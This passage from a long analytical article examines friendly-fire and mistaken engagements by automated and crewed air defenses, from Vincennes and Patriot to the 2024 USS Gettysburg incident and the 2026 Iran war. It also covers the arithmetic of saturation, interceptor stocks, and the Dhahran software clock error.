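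Its second recommendation was better sharing of information among Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and control planes. The Army began by giving battalion command centers satellite radios that linked them to the headquarters responsible for identifying and engaging aircraft. This was a sensible fix for the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado, but the F/A-18 shootdown shows its limits. In that case, two batteries and a command center were in contact and shared mistaken information. A Patriot unit therefore benefits more from a link to someone who knows where the friendly jets are than from a link to another Patriot unit.

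The board's remaining recommendation was to give operators more control over Patriot's engagements by changing the software, displays and training. The Army improved the software that classifies and correlates tracks. It also tried moving the decision to fire from the two people in a battery's van to a larger team at the battalion, modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis ship.

In 2006 the Army tested the new software and the new team together. Hawley reports that fratricides like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard, so it is hard to say how much of the problem lay in the design. Army evaluators concluded that the software required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. According to Hawley, these problems were mostly ignored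 in the request to release the software to units. He was not a neutral witness, since he had helped evaluate the test and had been warning the Army about such problems for years, but the evaluators' conclusion supports him.

By 2017, Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot is not always right. The Army had also added oversight of engagement decisions, and the Air Force still held authority for every shot. But training was not much longer, and most of the new material had been added to old courses. Operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

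Hawley was also worried about how the Army develops its systems. Engineers fix the detailed requirements at the start, and most of the serious testing with operators comes near the end, when schedules and budgets leave little room to change the design. Hawley wrote that specialists in human performance can predict fairly well what kinds of mistakes an automated system will lead people to make, but not when or how often. A warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley still saw the same approach to development in the programs meant to succeed Patriot.

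## Mistaken engagements by other defenses, 1988 to 2026

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, software mislabeled what the radar had found and people acted on the labels. Mistaken engagements by other air defenses have happened because a crew misread a correct display, set up its radar incorrectly, or lacked accurate information about another ship's plans. A tighter engagement envelope can prevent only some of these errors.

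### A crew that misread correct data

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Aegis-equipped ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to join the fight. About seven minutes after takeoff, the ship fired two missiles on the captain's orders.

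The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recordings with what crew members had reported aloud in the last minutes.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Height | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| IFF reply | A civilian code | A military code associated with Iranian F-14s |

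Aegis had measured the airliner correctly. The military code probably came from another aircraft, because a sailor had left his IFF query aimed at the area around the airport after the airliner had flown on. Another sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they saw. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of the track and deciding to fire. The captain of the *Sides*, a nearby frigate, was following the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat.

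The shootdown can fairly be called a human error, but the display made that error easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a sailor had to compare successive altitude readings on a small panel during a gun battle. The computer could have done this subtraction. The Navy's review recommended changing the display.

A fixed rule might have spared the airliner, depending on the threat the rule was written for. The airliner was at about 3,700 m and flying at about 195 m/s, too high and too slow to meet the criteria in the invented doctrine statement described earlier, which is for missiles. A rule meant to stop an attacking fighter would need a higher ceiling and a lower minimum speed, and might well have included the Airbus.

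### Guns that applied their rules to the wrong object

Phalanx makes a different kind of mistake, one that doesn't come from expectation or fear. In October 1989, the American ship *El Paso* used its Phalanx to shoot down a target drone in an exercise. The gun treated the falling wreckage as a continuing threat and fired again. Some of the rounds hit the bridge of another American ship, the *Iwo Jima*, and killed an officer. Phalanx's three tests cover only the target, not what is behind it.

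On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired anti-ship missiles toward the battleship *Missouri*, which released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar. A British destroyer, the *Gloucester*, shot down the one missile that came close. According to a later Pentagon report on depleted uranium, which Phalanx ammunition then contained, the frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx was in an automatic mode and locked on to the chaff. Four rounds hit the *Missouri* but killed nobody. Drifting chaff should be too slow to pass the gun's minimum-speed test, and the report's short account doesn't explain why this chaff passed.

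Human error played a larger part in the accident of June 1996. During an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6 attack plane was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* when the ship's Phalanx gun, which could not distinguish the plane from the target, hit the plane instead. Both airmen ejected safely. Investigators concluded that the *Yugiri*'s gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the plane was clear of the gun.

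There is no well-documented public case of Iron Dome hitting a crewed aircraft. Its best-known false alarm came in March 2018, when batteries near Gaza launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire. The Israeli military attributed the launches to overly sensitive settings. In 2021, during fighting with Hamas, Iron Dome shot down one of the Israeli army's own small drones. Israel publishes little about how the system operates, so the small number of known mistakes is weak evidence that mistakes are rare.

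### A radar that nobody had realigned

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air defense unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 about three minutes after it left Tehran. All 176 people aboard died. The unit was on alert for an American counterattack, but Iran had not closed its airspace to airliners.

According to the final report of Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, the unit had moved shortly before and had not realigned its equipment with north, so every bearing on its display was wrong by more than 100 degrees. The operator tried to report the track to the command center, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the approval his orders required.

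A bearing error of 105 degrees would show an aircraft that is 10 km away at a point about 16 km from its real position, but its distance, height and speed would still be correct. An operator using that display could see that something large was flying at an airliner's speed, but not that it was on the normal route out of Tehran's airport. This kind of fault defeats any limit based on location, including safe corridors.

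A Canadian government team that examined the shootdown in 2021 found no evidence that Iran had planned it, but did not think Iran had adequately explained it. The team put more weight on the failures of senior officials, who had left the airspace open and had not prepared their units to tell airliners from threats. The misalignment explains why one operator was confused, but a system in which one confused operator can destroy an airliner has other faults. Iran, which wrote the only detailed account, also had reasons to blame low-ranking personnel.

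### USS *Gettysburg*, 22 December 2024

The American cruiser *Gettysburg* had far better equipment than the Iranian unit, but it still fired on jets from its own strike group, which consisted of the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts. The group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier to fight the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen and had been attacking ships in the area for over a year. The *Gettysburg* was in charge of the group's air defense.

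The cruiser had operated with the group it was defending on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned 10-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). It took no part in planning the air strikes that the carrier launched against Yemen that night, and many sailors in its combat information center did not know when the jets would leave or return.

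Air Force Times gives a timeline from the Navy's 152-page investigation. The timeline uses Universal Time, so it places the shots late on 21 December, when it was early on 22 December in the Red Sea.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier launches its strikes on Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and jets, is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some strike jets to defend the ships |
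| Shortly before the shots | The jets start returning; the *Gettysburg*'s crew believes that all friendly aircraft have landed |
| 11:25–11:26 p.m. | The *Gettysburg* fires a missile at each of two F/A-18s |
| The next five minutes | Reports of friendly fire spread, but the battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

The first jet had been refueling other aircraft. Its two crew members watched the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone. When it turned toward them, they ejected, and the missile destroyed the jet. The pilot of the second jet used his afterburners to try to outrun the next missile, which passed one or two plane lengths behind him and fell into the sea. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

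The strike group's legal officer noticed almost at once that a track others had called a missile had a friendly marking. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The two launches were about a minute apart, so an immediate order to cease fire might have prevented the second. The investigation found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

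### How the jets became "unknown"

Several sources of information failed as the jets approached. The *Gettysburg*'s IFF system was malfunctioning. Because a helicopter was landing on the ship, the crew had to reduce the radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. The E-2D, a radar plane that watches the sky for the whole group, also had a radar fault. The sailors in the combat information center were changing shifts, and the new watch did not know about the IFF fault, as The Washington Times (2025) reports.

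TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the IFF display sometimes showed old replies, left out replies in Mode 5, the newest encrypted form of IFF, or failed to match replies with the tracks that ships share. Link 16 should have been a backup, because each jet uses it to broadcast its position and identity. But Link 16 had also been unreliable for weeks, and the *Gettysburg* had a fault affecting those position reports. The crew therefore labeled the jets "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

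The new watch did not know about the fault, and that may have mattered as much as the fault itself. Suppose, for illustration, that an unidentified inbound track is ten times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile, and that a working IFF system fails to show a friendly jet's reply 2 percent of the time. A missile never replies, so a missing reply is 50 times as likely if the track is a missile, and the odds shift from 10 to 1 in favor of a jet to 5 to 1 in favor of a missile. If the crew knows that the system is down half the time, it should expect to see no reply from a friendly jet 51 percent of the time. A missing reply is then only about twice as likely if the track is a missile, and the odds still favor a jet by about 5 to 1.

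The crew also started from worse odds than these, because they believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. If they had been right, anything flying toward the ships would almost certainly have been hostile. A returning jet and an attacking missile both fly toward the carrier, so the crew could not tell from the track's course that they were wrong.

### The verdict on the captain

The investigation found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. It concluded that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain a clear one. It also found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shots but did not challenge what was happening forcefully enough. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from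 Truman CSG* reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

Captain Justin Hodges left command of the *Gettysburg* in January 2025. The Navy redacted the names of the people it held responsible and any punishments, so the released report does not show whether the shootdown ended his command.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only human and organizational causes: too little joint training, too little questioning of decisions by the crew, and too little cohesion in the strike group. The Aviationist also writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although its article lists failures of the IFF system and the radar plane. The Navy's spending suggests that the equipment mattered a good deal. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy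 had invested more than $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis. Another said that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not just on cruisers, TWZ reports. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

Both explanations can be right. The captain ordered the shots, and nothing in the published findings suggests that Aegis fired by itself. A better-informed or more skeptical crew could have stopped him. But investigators concluded that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. It is also hard to blame the watch team for trusting an IFF display when nobody had told them it was broken. Faults had been recurring for weeks, and the strike group had done little about them. As with Patriot before 2003, word of a known fault had not reached the people who needed it.

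In February 2024, before the *Gettysburg* incident, a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, according to a Business Insider story reposted by Ubiratã Online. The missiles never reached the drone because the warship's radar malfunctioned. A different technical fault made the *Gettysburg*'s mistake more likely.

### Two cases from the 2026 war with Iran

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said in a statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

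Many readers took "air defenses" to mean missiles on the ground. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* said the general consensus pointed to a Patriot operated by Kuwait. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter instead suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. According to Ryan's summary in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

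Central Command's wording does not rule this out, because fighters on patrol are part of a country's air defenses. No final finding appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, which covers events up to 10 September, still relies on Central Command's original report. Two weeks later, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação*, wrote that public information had not fully explained the misidentification. He added that experts who had analyzed images thought an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one of the jets.

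Press reports attribute the worst friendly-fire loss of the war so far to a pilot who chose three targets, one after another. If they are right, the loss had nothing to do with a Patriot's operating mode and is little evidence about automated air defense. It was natural to suspect a Patriot at first, because Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but that would have counted a human error as a machine error.

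A week after the Kuwaiti incident, on 9 March, a Patriot interceptor exploded over homes in Bahrain. Bahrain's government and researchers who studied the explosion have given conflicting accounts of it. It may not have been a mistaken engagement, since an interceptor can hurt people on the ground without anyone misidentifying a target, either by malfunctioning or by hitting a real threat above a town. Better identification would not help in those cases, but limits on where a battery may intercept, or on how a stray interceptor destroys itself, might.

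### Whether people or machines err more often

The table sorts the cases by where the first important error arose and by who or what decided to fire.

| Case | What was hit or fired at | First important error | Who or what decided to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Airliner | Operators misread correct data | The captain |
| *El Paso*, 1989 | Falling wreckage, with a ship behind it | The gun's rules ignored what was behind the target | The gun's computer |
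| *Jarrett*, 1991 | Chaff, with a ship nearby | The gun mistook chaff for a target | The gun's computer |
| *Yugiri*, 1996 | Plane towing a target | An officer gave the order too early | The officer, though the gun aimed itself |
| Iron Dome, 2018 | Machine-gun fire | Settings were too sensitive | Not clear |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Airliner | A crew did not realign its equipment | The operator |
| German warship, 2024 | Allied drone | Not clear | Probably the crew |
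| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Two friendly jets | Faulty IFF and poor coordination | The captain |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Three allied jets | Not clear | A fighter pilot, according to press reports |
| Bahrain, 2026 | Disputed | Disputed | Not clear |

People made the decision in both cases that killed hundreds, and in most of the cases where it is clear who or what decided. This doesn't show that machines are safer, because the table lists only mistakes, and an error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of decisions. Suppose people decided wrongly five times and gun computers twice. If people had made 5,000 comparable decisions and the computers 200, the error rate would be 0.1 percent for people and 1 percent for computers. If the numbers were 500 and 20,000, the rates would be 1 percent and 0.01 percent.

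Nobody has published such counts. They would have to include every decision not to fire, such as each time a crew in the Persian Gulf examined an airliner and left it alone, and every missile that got through because a person or a computer did not fire. The Houthis tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times in the about 14 months before the *Gettysburg* fired on the jets, but that figure does not show how many tracks the crews examined or how many shots they took.

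The comparison would also have to be between similar tasks. Crews tend to switch to automatic when targets are close and fast, and to decide for themselves when the sky is full of aircraft that might be friendly, so people get more of the hard cases. Investigators look hardest at mistakes that kill, while a gun that fires at a false echo over an empty sea may lead only to a maintenance report. Several of the human decisions in the table also began with a machine's error or unclear display, so even a complete count would depend on how one divided the blame between people and machines.

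## Deception and saturation by an adversary

Even a complete count of past mistakes would describe only the conditions in which they happened, and an enemy can change those conditions. The British transponder failure and the false missile on an American screen in 2003 were accidents that Iraq's armed forces were not trying to cause. Such accidents depend on an unlucky combination of events, but an attacker who discovers the combination can recreate it deliberately and repeatedly.

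An adversary makes ordinary testing less informative. If a system handles 1,000 randomly chosen tracks without an error, its testers can be about 95 percent confident that it gets fewer than 3 in 1,000 such tracks wrong. But an enemy doesn't choose tracks at random. If the system fails on one unusual kind of track, the enemy can send only that kind, and the error rate in battle may then be close to 100 percent.

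### Decoys and evasion

A *decoy* is an object or signal that looks to a sensor like a real target. The system estimates that the decoy's properties fall inside the engagement envelope when they actually fall outside it. In June 1982, Israel flew drones toward Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The Syrians mistook them for attack aircraft, switched on their radars and fired, which revealed the radars' positions and used up missiles before the real aircraft arrived. Israel destroyed most of the batteries that day. More recently, Russia has mixed unarmed drones made of foam and plywood with the armed ones it sends against Ukraine.

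Tighter criteria make decoys more expensive. A slow drone is cheap to imitate, but a decoy that matches a ballistic missile's speed and path has to be something like a ballistic missile. Air resistance also slows a light decoy more than a heavy warhead, so they separate as they fall. Above the atmosphere, the two travel alike, which makes decoys a harder problem for interceptors that work there than for Patriot. Even Patriot had trouble in 1991, when Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell and the pieces acted as accidental decoys.

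*Evasion* means sending a real threat that falls outside the envelope. The invented doctrine statement described earlier covers only tracks faster than 270 m/s. A Shahed, an Iranian drone that explodes on hitting its target, flies at about 50 m/s. The captain could lower the minimum to 45 m/s, but the statement would then also cover helicopters, light planes and airliners coming in to land, if they met its other conditions.

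Defenders have more time against such drones. A radar 20 meters above the sea could in principle detect a drone flying at an altitude of 50 meters from about 48 km away, according to the horizon formula, some 16 minutes before it arrived. The crew still has to notice it and recognize it as a threat. Radar designers often filter out slow objects because birds and road traffic would otherwise clutter the screen. In July 2024, a Houthi drone reached Tel Aviv and killed a man. The Israeli military said its operators had detected the drone but, through human error, had not treated it as a threat.

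### The saturation calculation

An enemy can also defeat a system that classifies every track correctly, by sending more weapons than it can engage. Suppose a defense has four *engagement channels*, so it can engage four targets at once. Each engagement takes 10 seconds, and the attackers are within reach for 60 seconds. Each channel can complete six engagements, for a total of 24. With *N* attackers, *K* possible engagements, one shot per target and a success probability *p*, the average number of survivors is

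*N* − *p* × min(*N*, *K*)

where min(*N*, *K*) is the smaller of the two numbers. If 40 attackers arrive and *p* is 0.9, the defense destroys 21.6 of them on average and about 18 survive. Firing twice at each target would make this worse, because the defense could then engage only 12 targets.

| Attackers | Survivors, one shot per target | Survivors, two shots per target |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
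| 24 | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| 40 | 18.4 | 28.1 |
| 80 | 58.4 | 68.1 |

With one shot per target, a tenth of the first 24 attackers survive on average, and so does every attacker after that. Better interceptors help little beyond that point, since even perfect ones would only reduce the 18 survivors to 16. Halving the engagement time would reduce them to 4 or fewer. If waiting for a person's approval added 5 seconds to each engagement, the defense could complete only 16 engagements, and about 26 attackers would survive.

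Decoys make saturation cheaper. This defense would let through about 2 of 20 armed drones. If the enemy adds 20 decoys that the radar can't distinguish from the armed drones, only about half of the 24 shots go to armed drones, and about 9 armed drones get through.

The calculation assumes that all the attackers come within range at the same time and that no two channels fire at the same target. If the same 40 attackers arrived evenly over ten minutes, the defense would have time to engage every one.

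### Magazine depth

In a longer attack, a defense may be limited by its *magazine depth*, the number of shots it can fire before it must reload. When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, it claimed to have fired 5,000 rockets in 20 minutes, while Israeli sources counted at least 3,000. An Iron Dome battery has three or four launchers with 20 interceptors each. Israel had about ten batteries, so together they could fire at most about 800 interceptors before reloading, and some were too far from Gaza to help. Iron Dome conserved interceptors by ignoring rockets headed for open ground, but some rockets still hit towns.

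The Red Sea campaign used interceptors more slowly. In January 2025, US Navy officers said their ships had fired about 220 missiles and 160 gun shells over 15 months of Houthi attacks. Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology*, one analyst's estimate, puts the average at two interceptors per Houthi missile and reports that US forces fired 230 interceptors to defend Israel in the 12-day war with Iran in June 2025. More than 150 of the interceptors fired in that war came from THAAD, an American system that stops ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot. According to CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*, the United States had 534 THAAD interceptors before the war, and the manufacturer had delivered none since August 2023.

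The war that began on 28 February 2026 was far larger. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, Iran launched over 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in four days. The interceptors lasted because the attacks shrank. After a week, drone launches had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile launches by 90 percent. Even so, by the April ceasefire US forces had fired between 1,060 and 1,430 of their roughly 2,330 Patriot PAC-3 interceptors, according to CSIS figures cited in *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026).

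The ceasefire collapsed in July. Rzeczpospolita's *USA mają problem* reports that by 10 November CSIS's estimate of Patriot interceptors used had risen to between 1,596 and 1,697, which would leave 633 to 734, plus perhaps 400 older PAC-2 missiles. The Pentagon keeps the real numbers secret, and estimates differ. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* cites CNN's sources as saying that US forces had used only about half of their Patriots but nearly 80 percent of their THAAD interceptors.

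Interceptors take years to replace. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin delivered a record 620 of the newest PAC-3 interceptors in 2025, and CSIS says about half of production goes to allies. At that rate, US forces would need more than five years to replace what they have fired. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projected three years or more, based on planned deliveries.

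Iran still has 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles, according to a US intelligence assessment cited in Homeland Security Newswire's *America Cannot Destroy Iran’s Missiles. China’s Will Be a Far Greater Challenge*. At two interceptors per missile, the remaining US PAC-3s would be enough for only about 317 to 367 of them. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger, because the United States has other interceptors, its allies have their own, and Iran cannot launch all its missiles at once.

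A shortage of interceptors can change how a defense fights. In July, the CSIS analysts Mark Cancian and Chris Park warned that low stocks might force the United States and its partners to "take more risks with interceptions", as Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. One such risk is firing fewer interceptors at each missile. If each interceptor works 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, firing two at each of 100 missiles uses 200 interceptors and lets through one missile on average. Firing one at each saves 100 interceptors but lets through ten. Longer warning gives people more time to think, and it also saves interceptors. If the crew has time to see whether the first shot worked before firing a second, it needs only about 110 interceptors to let through one missile on average.

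### Cost exchange

Analysts also compare the cost of an attacker's weapon with the cost of stopping it, a ratio they call the *cost exchange*. According to El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone*, a Shahed drone costs an estimated $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million, or 80 to 200 times as much. The article also gives prices of about $12 million for a THAAD interceptor and about $28 million for the most advanced version of the Navy's SM-3.

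El Cronista writes that Gulf states fired hundreds of Patriots at drones. CSIS says only that they may have used such expensive missiles against drones early in the war. It thinks US forces rarely did so and relied instead on guns and air-to-air missiles, some of which cost $1 million each.

An interceptor can be worth firing even if it costs more than the drone it destroys. Suppose a drone has a 50 percent chance of doing $10 million of damage. An interceptor that works 90 percent of the time prevents an expected $4.5 million of damage, which justifies spending $4 million. But if the battery can't replace the interceptor for years, its price matters less than the risk of being unable to stop a ballistic missile later. Commanders who save Patriots for the worst threats narrow the engagement envelope to conserve ammunition, even if doing so also protects friendly aircraft.

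### The attacks of November 2026

Iran resumed its attacks on Bahrain on 13 November after a lull of about two months. Khaleej Times' *Iran renews strikes on Bahrain after 2 months* (2026) gives numbers for two salvos, both tiny compared with those of the war's first week: two drones on 13 November and, by Iran's account, six on 15 November. On 18 November the attacks spread to Kuwait, and Gulf states reported intercepting missiles and drones from Iran and the Houthis, according to Alashray's *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts* (2026).

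Iran repeatedly claimed to have hit air defense equipment, including Patriot systems at Ali Al Salem and a radar at Bahrain's Sheikh Isa base. The US military called the Sheikh Isa claim false and said Iran's drones had caused no damage to American equipment. The competing statements don't settle what was hit, but radars are an obvious target because each battery has only one.

On 21 November, Iran said it had attacked two more Patriot radars with missiles and drones together. Bahrain denied that US positions had been hit and said the attack had started a fire at a civilian industrial site, injuring two people. Debris from successful interceptions also caused damage that night, according to The Times of Israel's *Bahrain reports 2nd Iranian attack tonight* (2026). On 1 December, a Saudi-led coalition reported shooting down two Houthi cruise missiles and six drones, according to Shafaq News'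 *Saudi-led coalition reports Riyadh-bound missile interceptions* (2026).

### Predictability against robustness

An enemy can learn a fixed envelope by watching which of its weapons draw fire. Suppose the enemy knows only that a system's minimum target speed lies between 100 and 300 m/s. Each well-chosen trial can halve that range, so seven trials would narrow it to less than 2 m/s. This works because the system behaves regularly, which also lets inspectors use the same trials to check a narrow envelope against its makers' claims.

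Widening the envelope closes some of the gaps but admits more harmless objects. The alternative is an *adaptive* envelope, in which the system revises its criteria as it encounters new threats. This would make the enemy's knowledge out of date, but also the inspectors' test results. An enemy could also influence what the system learns, for example by sending harmless drones along one route until the system learned to ignore them, and then sending an armed one. People are vulnerable to this too. Egypt's repeated exercises near the Suez Canal in 1973 helped persuade Israel that the preparations for a real attack were another exercise.

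Supporters of fixed rules can reply that a defense needs more than one rule. In a *layered* defense, a second weapon engages whatever gets past the first. In the saturation example, an inner layer that could make 12 engagements with a 70 percent success rate would cut the 18 survivors to about 10. An inner layer worked in practice in January 2024, when the American destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile. Ukraine uses cheaper layers, such as electronic jamming, mobile teams and interceptor drones, to save its Patriots for the most dangerous threats, according to The Washington Times.

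Each layer can keep simple, testable rules, but the layers together are harder to predict. Five systems with three modes each have 243 possible combinations. A friendly jet must also stay outside every layer's engagement envelope, since any one layer can shoot it down. If all the layers rely on the same radar or data network, one deception may fool them all.

*Randomization* makes it harder for an enemy to exploit what it has learned. Each day, a captain could choose at random among four sets of rules that the Navy had already tested. If an attack can get past only one of the four, it will work on about one day in four, and the enemy won't know which. The crew still knows which rules are active. Similarly, a good cipher stays secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. But testers have to check four sets of rules instead of one, and friendly pilots need either the day's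 settings or procedures that are safe under all four. Sharing the settings more widely makes leaks more likely, but restricting them makes it more likely that the ship will fire on friendly aircraft.

Rapid rule updates can close a gap after the enemy finds it, and people can die when an update is late. In February 1991, an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A Patriot battery there had been running for about 100 hours, and a small timing error had grown until the system was searching the wrong part of the sky for the missile. The Army had already written a correction, but it did not reach Dhahran until the next day.

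Frequent updates are also risky, because old test results may not apply to the new version. Suppose each update has a 2 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that testing misses. Over a year, the chance of at least one such fault is 2 percent with a single update and about 65 percent with weekly updates. More testing would lower the risk of each update but give the enemy more time to exploit the old rules.

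## How Aegis and Patriot took on new defensive missions

Since the 1980s, some updates have equipped Patriot and Aegis for missions that their original designers had not planned for, including destroying ballistic missiles and, once, a satellite.

Most of the expansions described below changed one term of the firing rule given earlier: the permitted set *E*, the estimates *x̂* or the operating mode.

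| Year | Enlargement | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Patriot can engage short-range ballistic missiles | *E*: target class and speed |
| 1991 | Patriot crews use automatic mode in combat | The mode |
| 2002 onward | Aegis ships intercept ballistic missiles above the atmosphere in tests | *E*: target class and height |
| 2008 | An Aegis ship shoots down a satellite | *E*: target class and speed, for one mission |
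| 2014 | Israeli Patriots shoot down drones | Which targets commanders thought worth an interceptor |
| 2016 | A land version of Aegis starts work in Romania | *E*: place |
| 2020 | An Aegis ship hits a mock intercontinental missile, using data from distant sensors | *E*: target speed; also the source of *x̂* |

### Patriot's inheritance from Safeguard

In 1961, the Army began planning the mobile system that became Patriot. Engineers designed it for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to Mach 2 (about 670 m/s), according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. A battery would operate in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection.

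Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, in which a person had to give the go-ahead and the computer then ran the battle. Hawley considers this reasonable for Safeguard because people would accept very high risks to stop a nuclear warhead, and little else at the edge of space could be mistaken for one.

A simple calculation shows how much the setting matters. Let *L* be the harm done if a real threat gets through and *F* the harm done by firing at something harmless. Firing does less harm on average when the probability that the track is a real threat exceeds

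*F* / (*F* + *L*)

Suppose a nuclear warhead would kill 100,000 people and a mistaken shot at the edge of space would kill 10. Firing is then the better choice if the chance of a real warhead is above 0.01 percent. Now suppose a conventional missile would kill 5 people on average and a mistaken shot would destroy an airliner with 200 aboard. The chance of a real missile would have to be above 97.6 percent to justify firing. Both sets of numbers are invented, but a system built for the first case can reasonably act on far weaker evidence than one built for the second.

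Hawley's early studies of Patriot suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because its rules were "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army therefore initially told units not to use it, but the mode stayed in the software because Safeguard had made it available and the Army could imagine Cold War emergencies in which it might help.

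Ballistic missiles gave the Army a reason to turn on Patriot's automatic mode. In 1986, engineers changed Patriot's software so that it could engage short-range ballistic missiles, and that September a Patriot intercepted one in a test. The Army deployed this upgrade, PAC-1, in July 1988, CSIS reports. PAC-2 followed with a new fuze, a new warhead and better guidance. By 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, Patriot crews were using automatic mode in combat.

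Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war much too pleased with Patriot, and so trusted its automatic mode more than it should have. On 29 January 1991, President George H.W. Bush said that thanks to technology like Patriot, "we can defend against ballistic missile attacks aimed at innocent civilians", in a speech quoted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. The Army's project manager later claimed success against 70 percent of the Scuds. GAO auditors found in *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) that two main documents behind this claim did not support it.

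### The failure at Dhahran

The Scud that killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran struck less than a month after the president's speech. Six Patriot batteries protected the area's airfields and seaports, but Alpha Battery, the one assigned to the air base, did not fire at the missile.

When Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and examines only a small region around that point, called the *range gate*. An object inside the gate confirms the track. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

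The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the software multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, much as 1/3 does in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut them off. The stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), as the computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out. That is too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error is

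360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated how far the gate would move.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the gate would miss the Scud. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100.

These shifts assume a target moving at about 2,000 m/s. For a Mach 2 aircraft and a battery that had been running for four hours, the same clock error would have moved the gate by only about 9 meters. At Dhahran, the target was three times as fast and the battery had been running 25 times as long, so the shift was 75 times as large.

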